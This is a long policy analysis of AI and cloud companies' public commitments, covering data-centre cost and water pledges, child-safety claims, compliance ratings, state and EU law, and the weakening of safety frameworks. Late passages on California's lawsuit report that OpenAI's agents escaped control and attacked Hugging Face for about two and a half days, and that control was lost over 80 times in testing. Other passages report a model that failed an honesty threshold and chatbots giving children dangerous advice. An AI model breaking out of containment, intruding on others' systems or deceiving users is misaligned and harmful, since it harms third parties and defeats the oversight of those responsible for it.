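Data centres raise other customers' electricity bills in two ways, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Utilities build new lines and substations for them and spread the cost across all customers, and the extra demand pushes up the market price of power. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) shows that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. The price in the latest auction was $325.

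AI and cloud companies began promising to cover these costs in early 2026. In January, Microsoft said in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to protect residents. Anthropic made its promise on 11 February, according to Plautz's *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (2026). In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic committed to pay for all the grid upgrades that connect its data centres, and to "estimate and cover" its effect on prices where it hasn't yet brought new power online.

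On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to pay the full cost of their power and its infrastructure, whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge is nonbinding. President Trump said data centres "need some P.R. help", according to Inside Climate News.

| Promise | Figures that would check it | Who has them |
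|---|---|---|
| Pay for grid upgrades | What the upgrades cost and what the utility charged the company | The utility and the state regulator |
| Pay for power even if unused | The contract's minimum charge, metered use and bills | The utility and the state regulator |
| Cover the effect on market prices | The price with and without the company's demand | Nobody directly, because the second price is an estimate |
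| Replace more water than the company uses | Metered use and the water each project returns | The water utility has the first, but the second is often an estimate |
| Turn down local tax breaks | Payments in the town's budget | Anyone |

The first two promises are the easiest to enforce because regulators can write them into a tariff, the schedule of prices and terms that a utility must apply. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes Virginia's version. Very large users there must sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay at least 85% of their contracted network costs and 60% of their generation costs, even if they use no power. If those costs were $10 million and $20 million a year, a data centre that closed early would still owe $20.5 million a year. Other customers could have to pay the remaining $9.5 million,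 so a company could obey Virginia's rule and still break its promise to pay in full.

Sometimes only the regulator can check a company's effect on society. In December 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission conditionally approved power contracts for a site that will serve OpenAI and Oracle, with extra safeguards for other customers (*MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center*, 2025). The Michigan Attorney General (2025) objected to the lack of a full hearing and of access to the unredacted contract. Residents therefore have to trust the commission's reading of the contract.

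Anthropic's promise covers data centres that it develops with partners. For capacity that it leases in existing data centres, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. A company with a promise like this could reduce its obligations by leasing capacity instead of building it.

### Which company raised the price?

Effects on market prices are harder to check than payments for a substation. PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the charges from the latest auction. The monitor's published analyses of earlier auctions compare the actual result with a calculation that leaves data centres out. That is a reasonable counterfactual for the whole industry, but it doesn't show how much of the total each company is responsible for.

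A region might have 100 gigawatts of cheap capacity, with other customers needing 98 and three AI companies adding one each. The 101st gigawatt would require an expensive plant, raising the price for everyone and costing the other customers $900 million. If any one of the three companies left, the price would fall back, so by that test each caused the whole $900 million. If the companies are counted in order of arrival, the third caused all of it and the first two caused none. An equal split gives $300 million each. Anthropic could honestly "estimate and cover" its share by any of these methods, and in its announcement it neither chose one nor set a date for publishing the results.

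A company can also keep a promise without changing anything. In *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*, an industry expert told Latitude Media that many utilities already had tariffs with the features the pledge describes. Where that is true, the companies are taking credit for the regulators' work. The pledge may matter more in states without such rules. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had joined it by July. But in October, in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, Jacobs (2026) still called the protections adopted so far "half-measures".

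### Water and local taxes

Microsoft has promised to publish water use for each of its data-centre regions and to improve its water-use intensity by 40% by 2030. Intensity is the water used per unit of activity, so if Microsoft cut it by 40% but tripled its activity, its total water use would rise by 80%. A town also couldn't work out from a regional figure how much water its own data centre takes, although the local water utility could read that from a meter.

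The company also promises to return more water than it withdraws, partly by finding leaks in public pipes and restoring wetlands. A utility can measure how much water a pipe was losing before its repair, but it might have fixed the pipe a year later without the company's help. The gallons credited to restored wetlands are calculated with a formula.

The effect of Microsoft's promise to turn down local property tax breaks is much easier to measure. A 2023 agreement with Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, entitled the company to as much as $5 million a year. In September 2026, the village's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive* announced that $4.9 million of it would go back to the village and $100,000 to a county development group. The agreement shows what would have happened without the promise, and residents can check the 2027 budget for the money.

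### Have the pledges won permission to build?

The R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier* says one term of the White House pledge appears to be "the price of retaining a social license to operate", meaning the public's willingness to let the companies build. There is some evidence that good conduct helps. In October, planning commissioners in Van Buren Township, Michigan, voted 5–1 for Google's data centre. Several praised the company's efforts to limit noise, and one said that if a data centre was coming, "I personally would want Google" (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*). However, the commissioners were voting on a single site plan, so Google wasn't competing against a rival with weaker promises.

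Voters elsewhere were less welcoming. In November they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

Counts of blocked projects are harder to interpret. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. The second-quarter figure was 45, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The fall came just after the signing of the White House pledge, but the first quarter may have been unusual because state legislatures had been considering hundreds of data-centre bills early in the year. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reported that a different tracker counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Isolating the pledges' effect would require comparing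 similar towns that did and didn't receive enforceable promises.

The pledges to cover electricity costs may also address the wrong complaint, so a company could keep them in full and still face public opposition. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres. Only 15% of those opponents mentioned energy costs, while 50% mentioned the effect on resources and 14% a negative view of AI itself.

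### Are one company's products safer for children?

OpenAI says it protects minors with a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version of ChatGPT for anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, disputes the company's safety claims. It cites OpenAI's page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide.

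Kentucky had already sued Character.AI, an AI companion service. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", Tech Policy Press reported.

"Industry-leading" is a comparison with rivals, so a test of the claim has to cover them too. On each chatbot, an outside laboratory could open 1,000 accounts that behave like those of 14-year-olds, count how many receive the protective version, and then hold the same scripted conversations about self-harm. Even a tool that recognises 95% of two million minors would leave 100,000 of them in the adult version.

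Such a test measures the safeguard, not the harm it prevents. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, 70 of whom would come to serious harm in an average year without the safeguard. Chance alone would typically move that count by about eight in either direction. If the safeguard prevented seven cases, the company couldn't reliably detect the drop from one year's figures, and it would still have to rule out changes in schools, families and rival apps as the cause.

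Florida's evidence has the same problem. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint cites a study in which chatbots made errors in around 45% of answers about world events. That bears on ChatGPT's reliability, but it doesn't show how many children were harmed. The state may not need that number, since a deception case can depend on whether the company's claims misled people. The suits therefore give companies a reason to stop calling a product "safe" and either make narrower claims they can prove or make none.

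### What company reports can show about jobs

Payroll records could confirm how many people a company employs locally, but not how many jobs it has added to the area. Mount Pleasant counts more than 550 employees at Microsoft's data-centre campus. If 200 of them left similar jobs nearby and their old employers didn't replace them, the area gained more than 350 jobs, not 550.

The effect of the models themselves is much harder to trace. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index that sorts samples of conversations with Claude by kind of work. In the first edition, about 37% fell under computing and mathematics. The reports are useful because outsiders couldn't otherwise learn what people use Claude for, but they don't show whether users later got a raise or lost a job.

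Training programmes have the same problem as the lottery example. OpenAI promised in 2025 to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, and Microsoft says its Virginia training partnerships have helped hundreds of people earn certificates. Anyone with the records could count the certificates, but not the holders who found work because of them. Anthropic's pledge of stock to a public benefit fund is similar, because a share register can confirm the gift but not what the money achieves.

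One developer's effect on employment is especially hard to isolate when competing models are similar. Say an insurer adopts Claude and cuts 20 of its 100 claims clerks. If Claude hadn't existed, the insurer might have bought GPT-6.2 Astra and cut 19. In that case, AI eliminated 20 jobs, but only one was lost because of Anthropic. The more similar the models are, the smaller any one developer's effect is, good or bad. Many businesses also use models from several developers, and interest rates and demand affect hiring too.

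Economists often study AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to it, but this method can't separate Anthropic's effect from OpenAI's. A developer could help isolate its own effect by giving a new product to a random half of its business customers six months early and letting independent researchers track employment in both groups. The experiment would still miss jobs lost or gained at the customers' competitors.

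### Choosing the flattering measurement

A company that reports on its own effects can report only those that make it look good, or measure them under favourable conditions. Volkswagen did the latter with the diesel cars it advertised in the United States as "clean diesel". In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to two of its models and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. US regulators announced in 2015 that software in the cars detected official tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during those tests. The next year Volkswagen agreed to settlements worth up to $14.7 billion.

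A specific promise and an official measurement are not always enough. Volkswagen's cars had to meet a precise limit in a government test, but the test failed because the company could tell when it was happening. A data centre's electricity readings are harder to fake because the meter runs all the time and the utility bills from it. Continuous metering of this kind is the best argument for narrow promises enforced locally, which can also pass most of the five-part test. A town could cap a data centre's water use in its permit, publish the meter readings and fine the company for every day over the cap. The company couldn't then report only its best month or quietly change how water use was defined.

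An AI company could still choose which promises to make. It might accept a strict cap on its data centers' water use, advertise its perfect record of meeting the cap, and never let anyone test how its chatbot responds to teenagers. Towns can prevent some of this by choosing the measurements themselves before they grant a permit, but their planning commissions have no such power over chatbots.

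## Have AI companies kept their commitments, and what does breaking one cost?

Running a chatbot doesn't require a local permit, so outsiders checking whether an AI company keeps its promises usually have to start with what the company publishes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the eight commitments of 2023 this way. Seven companies made the commitments initially, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple signed in 2024.

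The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, companies had promised to protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. That promise became three questions: does the company have cybersecurity measures for the weights, does it watch for insider threats, and does it limit access to staff who need it? A company earned a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

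The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company with good defences may keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

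The scoring could also be too generous, since a company could earn the point for advancing AI safety research with a small team or a large one. The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have done the same work without promising anything. The 53% is therefore best read as a measure of how much companies had said about their promises, and the share they kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the promises, so a company that ignored one risked only bad publicity.

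### Three accusations of broken rules

The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific, so it is easier to accuse a company of breaching one. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases from early 2026 and before. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to these policies.

xAI's is the clearest. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

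OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

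Google had promised new risk evaluations after any "material increase in performance". That same month it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied and that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe.

Each company had a defence, and no independent body had the authority to rule on it before release. xAI had set a numerical limit on a named test, so anyone could see that the model exceeded it, but the company could still dispute which models the limit covered. Gallagher reports no penalty in any of the three cases.

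### What the ratings reward

Two regular ratings try to fill this gap by comparing companies. One is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

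Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade hadn't changed since the previous edition, and its framework still got the best mark of the nine. Anthropic kept first place after giving up its best-known promise because its rivals had retreated too.

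Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model (such as data, computing power and labour), the model itself, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

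Part of that fall comes from changes in the method. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, and had to collect the evidence themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

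| | White House compliance study | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do public documents show that the company did what it promised? | How good are its safety practices, in experts' judgement? | How much does it disclose? |
| Companies | 16 | 9 | 13 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
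| Average | 53% | About a D+ | About 41 |

Each rating has a different winner, so a company can usually find one on which it scores well. IBM earned the highest transparency score in the index's history but got zero for model weights in the White House study. Both scores can be accurate, because a company can publish where its training data came from without saying how it guards the finished model. A hospital relying on a single score would therefore need to know what that score doesn't measure.

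The ratings aren't fully independent of one another either. Klyman and his Stanford colleague Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and the study's method came from the index.

### Raters with opinions

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share that concern. Some of the indicators reflect this position. One records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another records whether it filled in the institute's own survey. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still test its models carefully.

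Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add the controls they need. This is a fair complaint about some of the measures, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

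The finding about pause promises is more useful than the letter grades because readers can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed.

The Transparency Index relies less on opinion but rewards paperwork. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher, and concluded that scores depend a good deal on effort. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, a developer could improve its documents without improving its conduct.

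### Did a score change what companies did?

The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that one did. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Three smaller developers got about half their points from new disclosures. Some disclosures were easy, since several companies only had to clarify that they used no human labour to create training data. But several also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

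The improvement didn't last. Between 2024 and 2025 Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and OpenAI lost 14. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

Evidence for the Safety Index's influence is weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the companies' participation showed that they cared. He has an interest in saying so, and a company can answer a questionnaire without changing its practices.

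The evidence that transparency affects sales is only suggestive. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may be demanding the information, or these companies may have fewer secrets worth keeping because most of them aren't competing to build the most capable model. Settling the question would require matching the scores to contracts, as Jin and Leslie matched hygiene grades to restaurants' sales tax records.

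### What the law adds

If customers don't punish a broken promise, a court might. Several laws can do this, and they cover different statements.

| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's published framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
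| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that mislead consumers on something important | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually no fine for a first offence; about $53,000 for each violation of an earlier order | In force |
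| California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading claims and other unfair or unlawful business conduct | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | In force |
| Federal securities law | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | No fixed limit; investors' losses determine much of the bill | In force |

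SB 53 enforces commitments most directly, because it legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the earlier example, a careless developer gained $5 million by promising tests and skipping them, so a single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the state were certain to find out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

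Supporters of the law can reply that it has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can write better rules later. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. On this view, the law's first few years should be judged by what California learns, and a modest fine is enough if it makes companies file honest reports.

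Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, but these agents broke into computers.

Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York, and all three are built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

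### Larger fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties of up to 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion for the same $40 billion company. Even a 1-in-200 chance of paying that would mean an expected loss of $6 million, enough to deter the careless developer in the example. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission has had this power for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will be used.

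The EU's code of practice is separate from the Act and voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission takes promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives them some legal weight. Much of the checking happens in private. Signatories give their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to manage a severe risk. The Commission could therefore know that a company had broken a commitment without customers knowing.

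### Laws against misleading people

Older laws may matter more, because they cover promises that no AI statute requires. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state says these statements were misleading and that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. The state also describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

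OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The first point may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public. If every laboratory has trouble containing its agents, a laboratory has more reason to be sure its own are under control before claiming so.

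A maximum of $2,500 per violation is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count violations in large numbers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The OpenAI case may decide whether the company's statements about its test environments reached as many people in a form that a court would count.

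The case also shows how hard it can be to check a promise, even with legal powers. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a hospital could not have checked the promise by sending OpenAI a questionnaire.

Florida's Attorney General is trying to increase the penalty in another way, by asking the court to hold Altman personally liable in a suit brought under the state's deceptive practices law. A fine that is trivial for a company could matter a great deal to the person who decides whether to delay a release.

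The FTC enforces a similar federal law, but usually in two steps. It first gets a company to accept an order, and can then seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC's AI cases have been much smaller. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000.

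### Misleading investors

Securities law gives shareholders a reason to check safety claims that customers ignore. In 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent safety certificates and assuring investors that its dams met the strictest international standards. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. An AI company that made a false statement about how it tests its models could face a similar case if the truth came out and its share price fell.

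The SEC's early AI cases were about exaggerated claims rather than danger. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

A prospectus exposes a company to more legal risk than most documents do. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over an important false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that normally covers a company's forecasts also does not apply when it first sells shares to the public. These rules help explain why Anthropic's prospectus had many warnings and few firm promises.

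Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A careless company can say "we take safety seriously" with little legal risk, but it could be sued for saying "an outside laboratory tests every model 30 days before release" if that were false. Companies that make specific commitments therefore take on a legal risk that vaguer rivals avoid.

### Could Congress override the states?

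The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, as Gallagher recounts. A House draft in June from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft under negotiation in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

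None of this had become law by mid-November. Barmann noted that a comprehensive bill was still before Congress even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. After the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible. A company that builds its compliance around SB 53 therefore can't be sure the same rules will apply next year.

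### Does law replace competition or support it?

Law could weaken competition on governance by setting a minimum standard that every company has to meet, which would leave buyers with less to choose between. Or it could strengthen competition by making promises beyond that minimum easier to believe, because a company that lied about them would risk a lawsuit.

More of the evidence so far suggests that safety frameworks are becoming a minimum requirement. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Having a framework once set Anthropic apart, but now it is closer to the SOC 2 report that a hospital asks for, which every serious bidder has.

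Anthropic's response to SB 53 also suggests that companies will limit their legal duties. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no required safeguards. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed the framework and learn very little about whether it had followed the more demanding Responsible Scaling Policy.

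A company can still be liable for false statements about its voluntary promises, even if it keeps them in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, could face a claim for misleading customers or investors if it told them it had followed its scaling policy when it hadn't. SB 53 also forbids a developer from making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. The same laws could apply to a company that signed the White House accord and then falsely reported that its audits had taken place.

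These laws punish false statements, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. Anthropic broke no law by publicly dropping its pause promise. The companies that replaced firm promises with ones that depend on what their rivals do also made themselves harder to sue, whether or not they intended to. A careful developer could set itself apart by staying specific while its rivals become vague, because each precise promise would expose it to a penalty that a careless company wouldn't risk. That would be a costly signal in Spence's sense, but only if buyers believed that courts would impose the penalty. A ruling against OpenAI in California would give them a reason to believe it. If OpenAI won because its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, companies would have another reason to keep their own assurances general.

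## Does competition strengthen safety commitments or wear them down?

Companies may change their promises because they fear a lawsuit or because rivals put pressure on them. Pressure from rivals can strengthen or weaken safety commitments. Suppose three developers each plan six weeks of safety tests before a release. If one cuts its tests to two weeks and gains customers, the others have a reason to cut theirs. But if one publishes its test results and wins a hospital's contract, the others have a reason to publish theirs.

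### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would press rivals to match it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces when the largest rivals published their own frameworks.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Government pressure at the time |
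|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | General White House commitments |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | No deadline for a framework |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit four days later |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | Seoul deadline |

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence that competition had an effect, because it came quickly and without a deadline. Google DeepMind was probably preparing for Seoul as well as watching its rivals. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft sell different products to different buyers, so a deadline is a much likelier reason than fear of losing customers for all three to have acted in the same month. But a promise to governments wasn't always enough either, since more companies had signed at Seoul than had published a framework by December 2025.

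Anthropic's example may have had more influence through legislators. Williams and Freund observe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic and its early imitators showed lawmakers what a developer could accept, and lawmakers then required something similar of companies that had never faced pressure from customers. The drawback is that a company can also influence the rules it will face by publishing a lenient framework first.

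Rivals copied the less demanding parts of Anthropic's policy more readily than the most demanding part, the conditions for halting development. A third of the published frameworks left those conditions out.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Several companies also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor was careless. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 considered how much risk their models added beyond the risk from competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company does little extra harm by offering the same help.

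OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. The clause allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition is weak. If the other developer's safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own from 95% to 61% and still satisfy it.

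Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model if similar public models have weaker security. Meta treats a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". That commitment could become meaningless if two companies had equally dangerous models, because each could point out that an attacker might have used the other's, and neither model would count as critical. Meta hasn't made clear how it applies the test.

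Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably, since they can't see most of a rival's safeguards. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't even establish whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold.

Harm can also grow with the number of users. Suppose a careless chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. If a careful rival with a billion conversations a month relaxed its safeguards to match, about 1,000 more of those conversations would contain such advice. Williams and colleagues note that the reasoning would sound strange in aviation, where no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

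### The end of Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic had a clause of this kind from the beginning, and it grew until it replaced the main promise.

| | Version 1, September 2023 | Version 2, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | Pause development and release | Delay only in two situations, both involving extremely capable models |
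| If a rival is careless | Loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with government | May lower safeguards if the rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Many of the stricter safeguards are only recommendations for the whole industry |

Smaller revisions in between mostly loosened the company's commitments. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its next security level so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it had reached that level. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question depended little on theft. The argument is reasonable, but changing the standard so soon before meeting it invites suspicion.

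Version 3, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pause promise. It also changed protection against theft by hostile states from a requirement for future models to a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and it added the regular risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

The remaining duty to delay, set out in an appendix on competitors, applies only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a rival has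 a much better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but does not commit to delaying while it does so.

These promises don't cover the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, a close race with one careless rival. In autumn 2026 the strongest models lost their lead after as little as two days, so Anthropic could rarely have been sure that it was well ahead. And a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the careful ones. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

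Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund report that another reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

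Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version but came to see it more favourably. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. They also think Anthropic could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as by setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve powerful models. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

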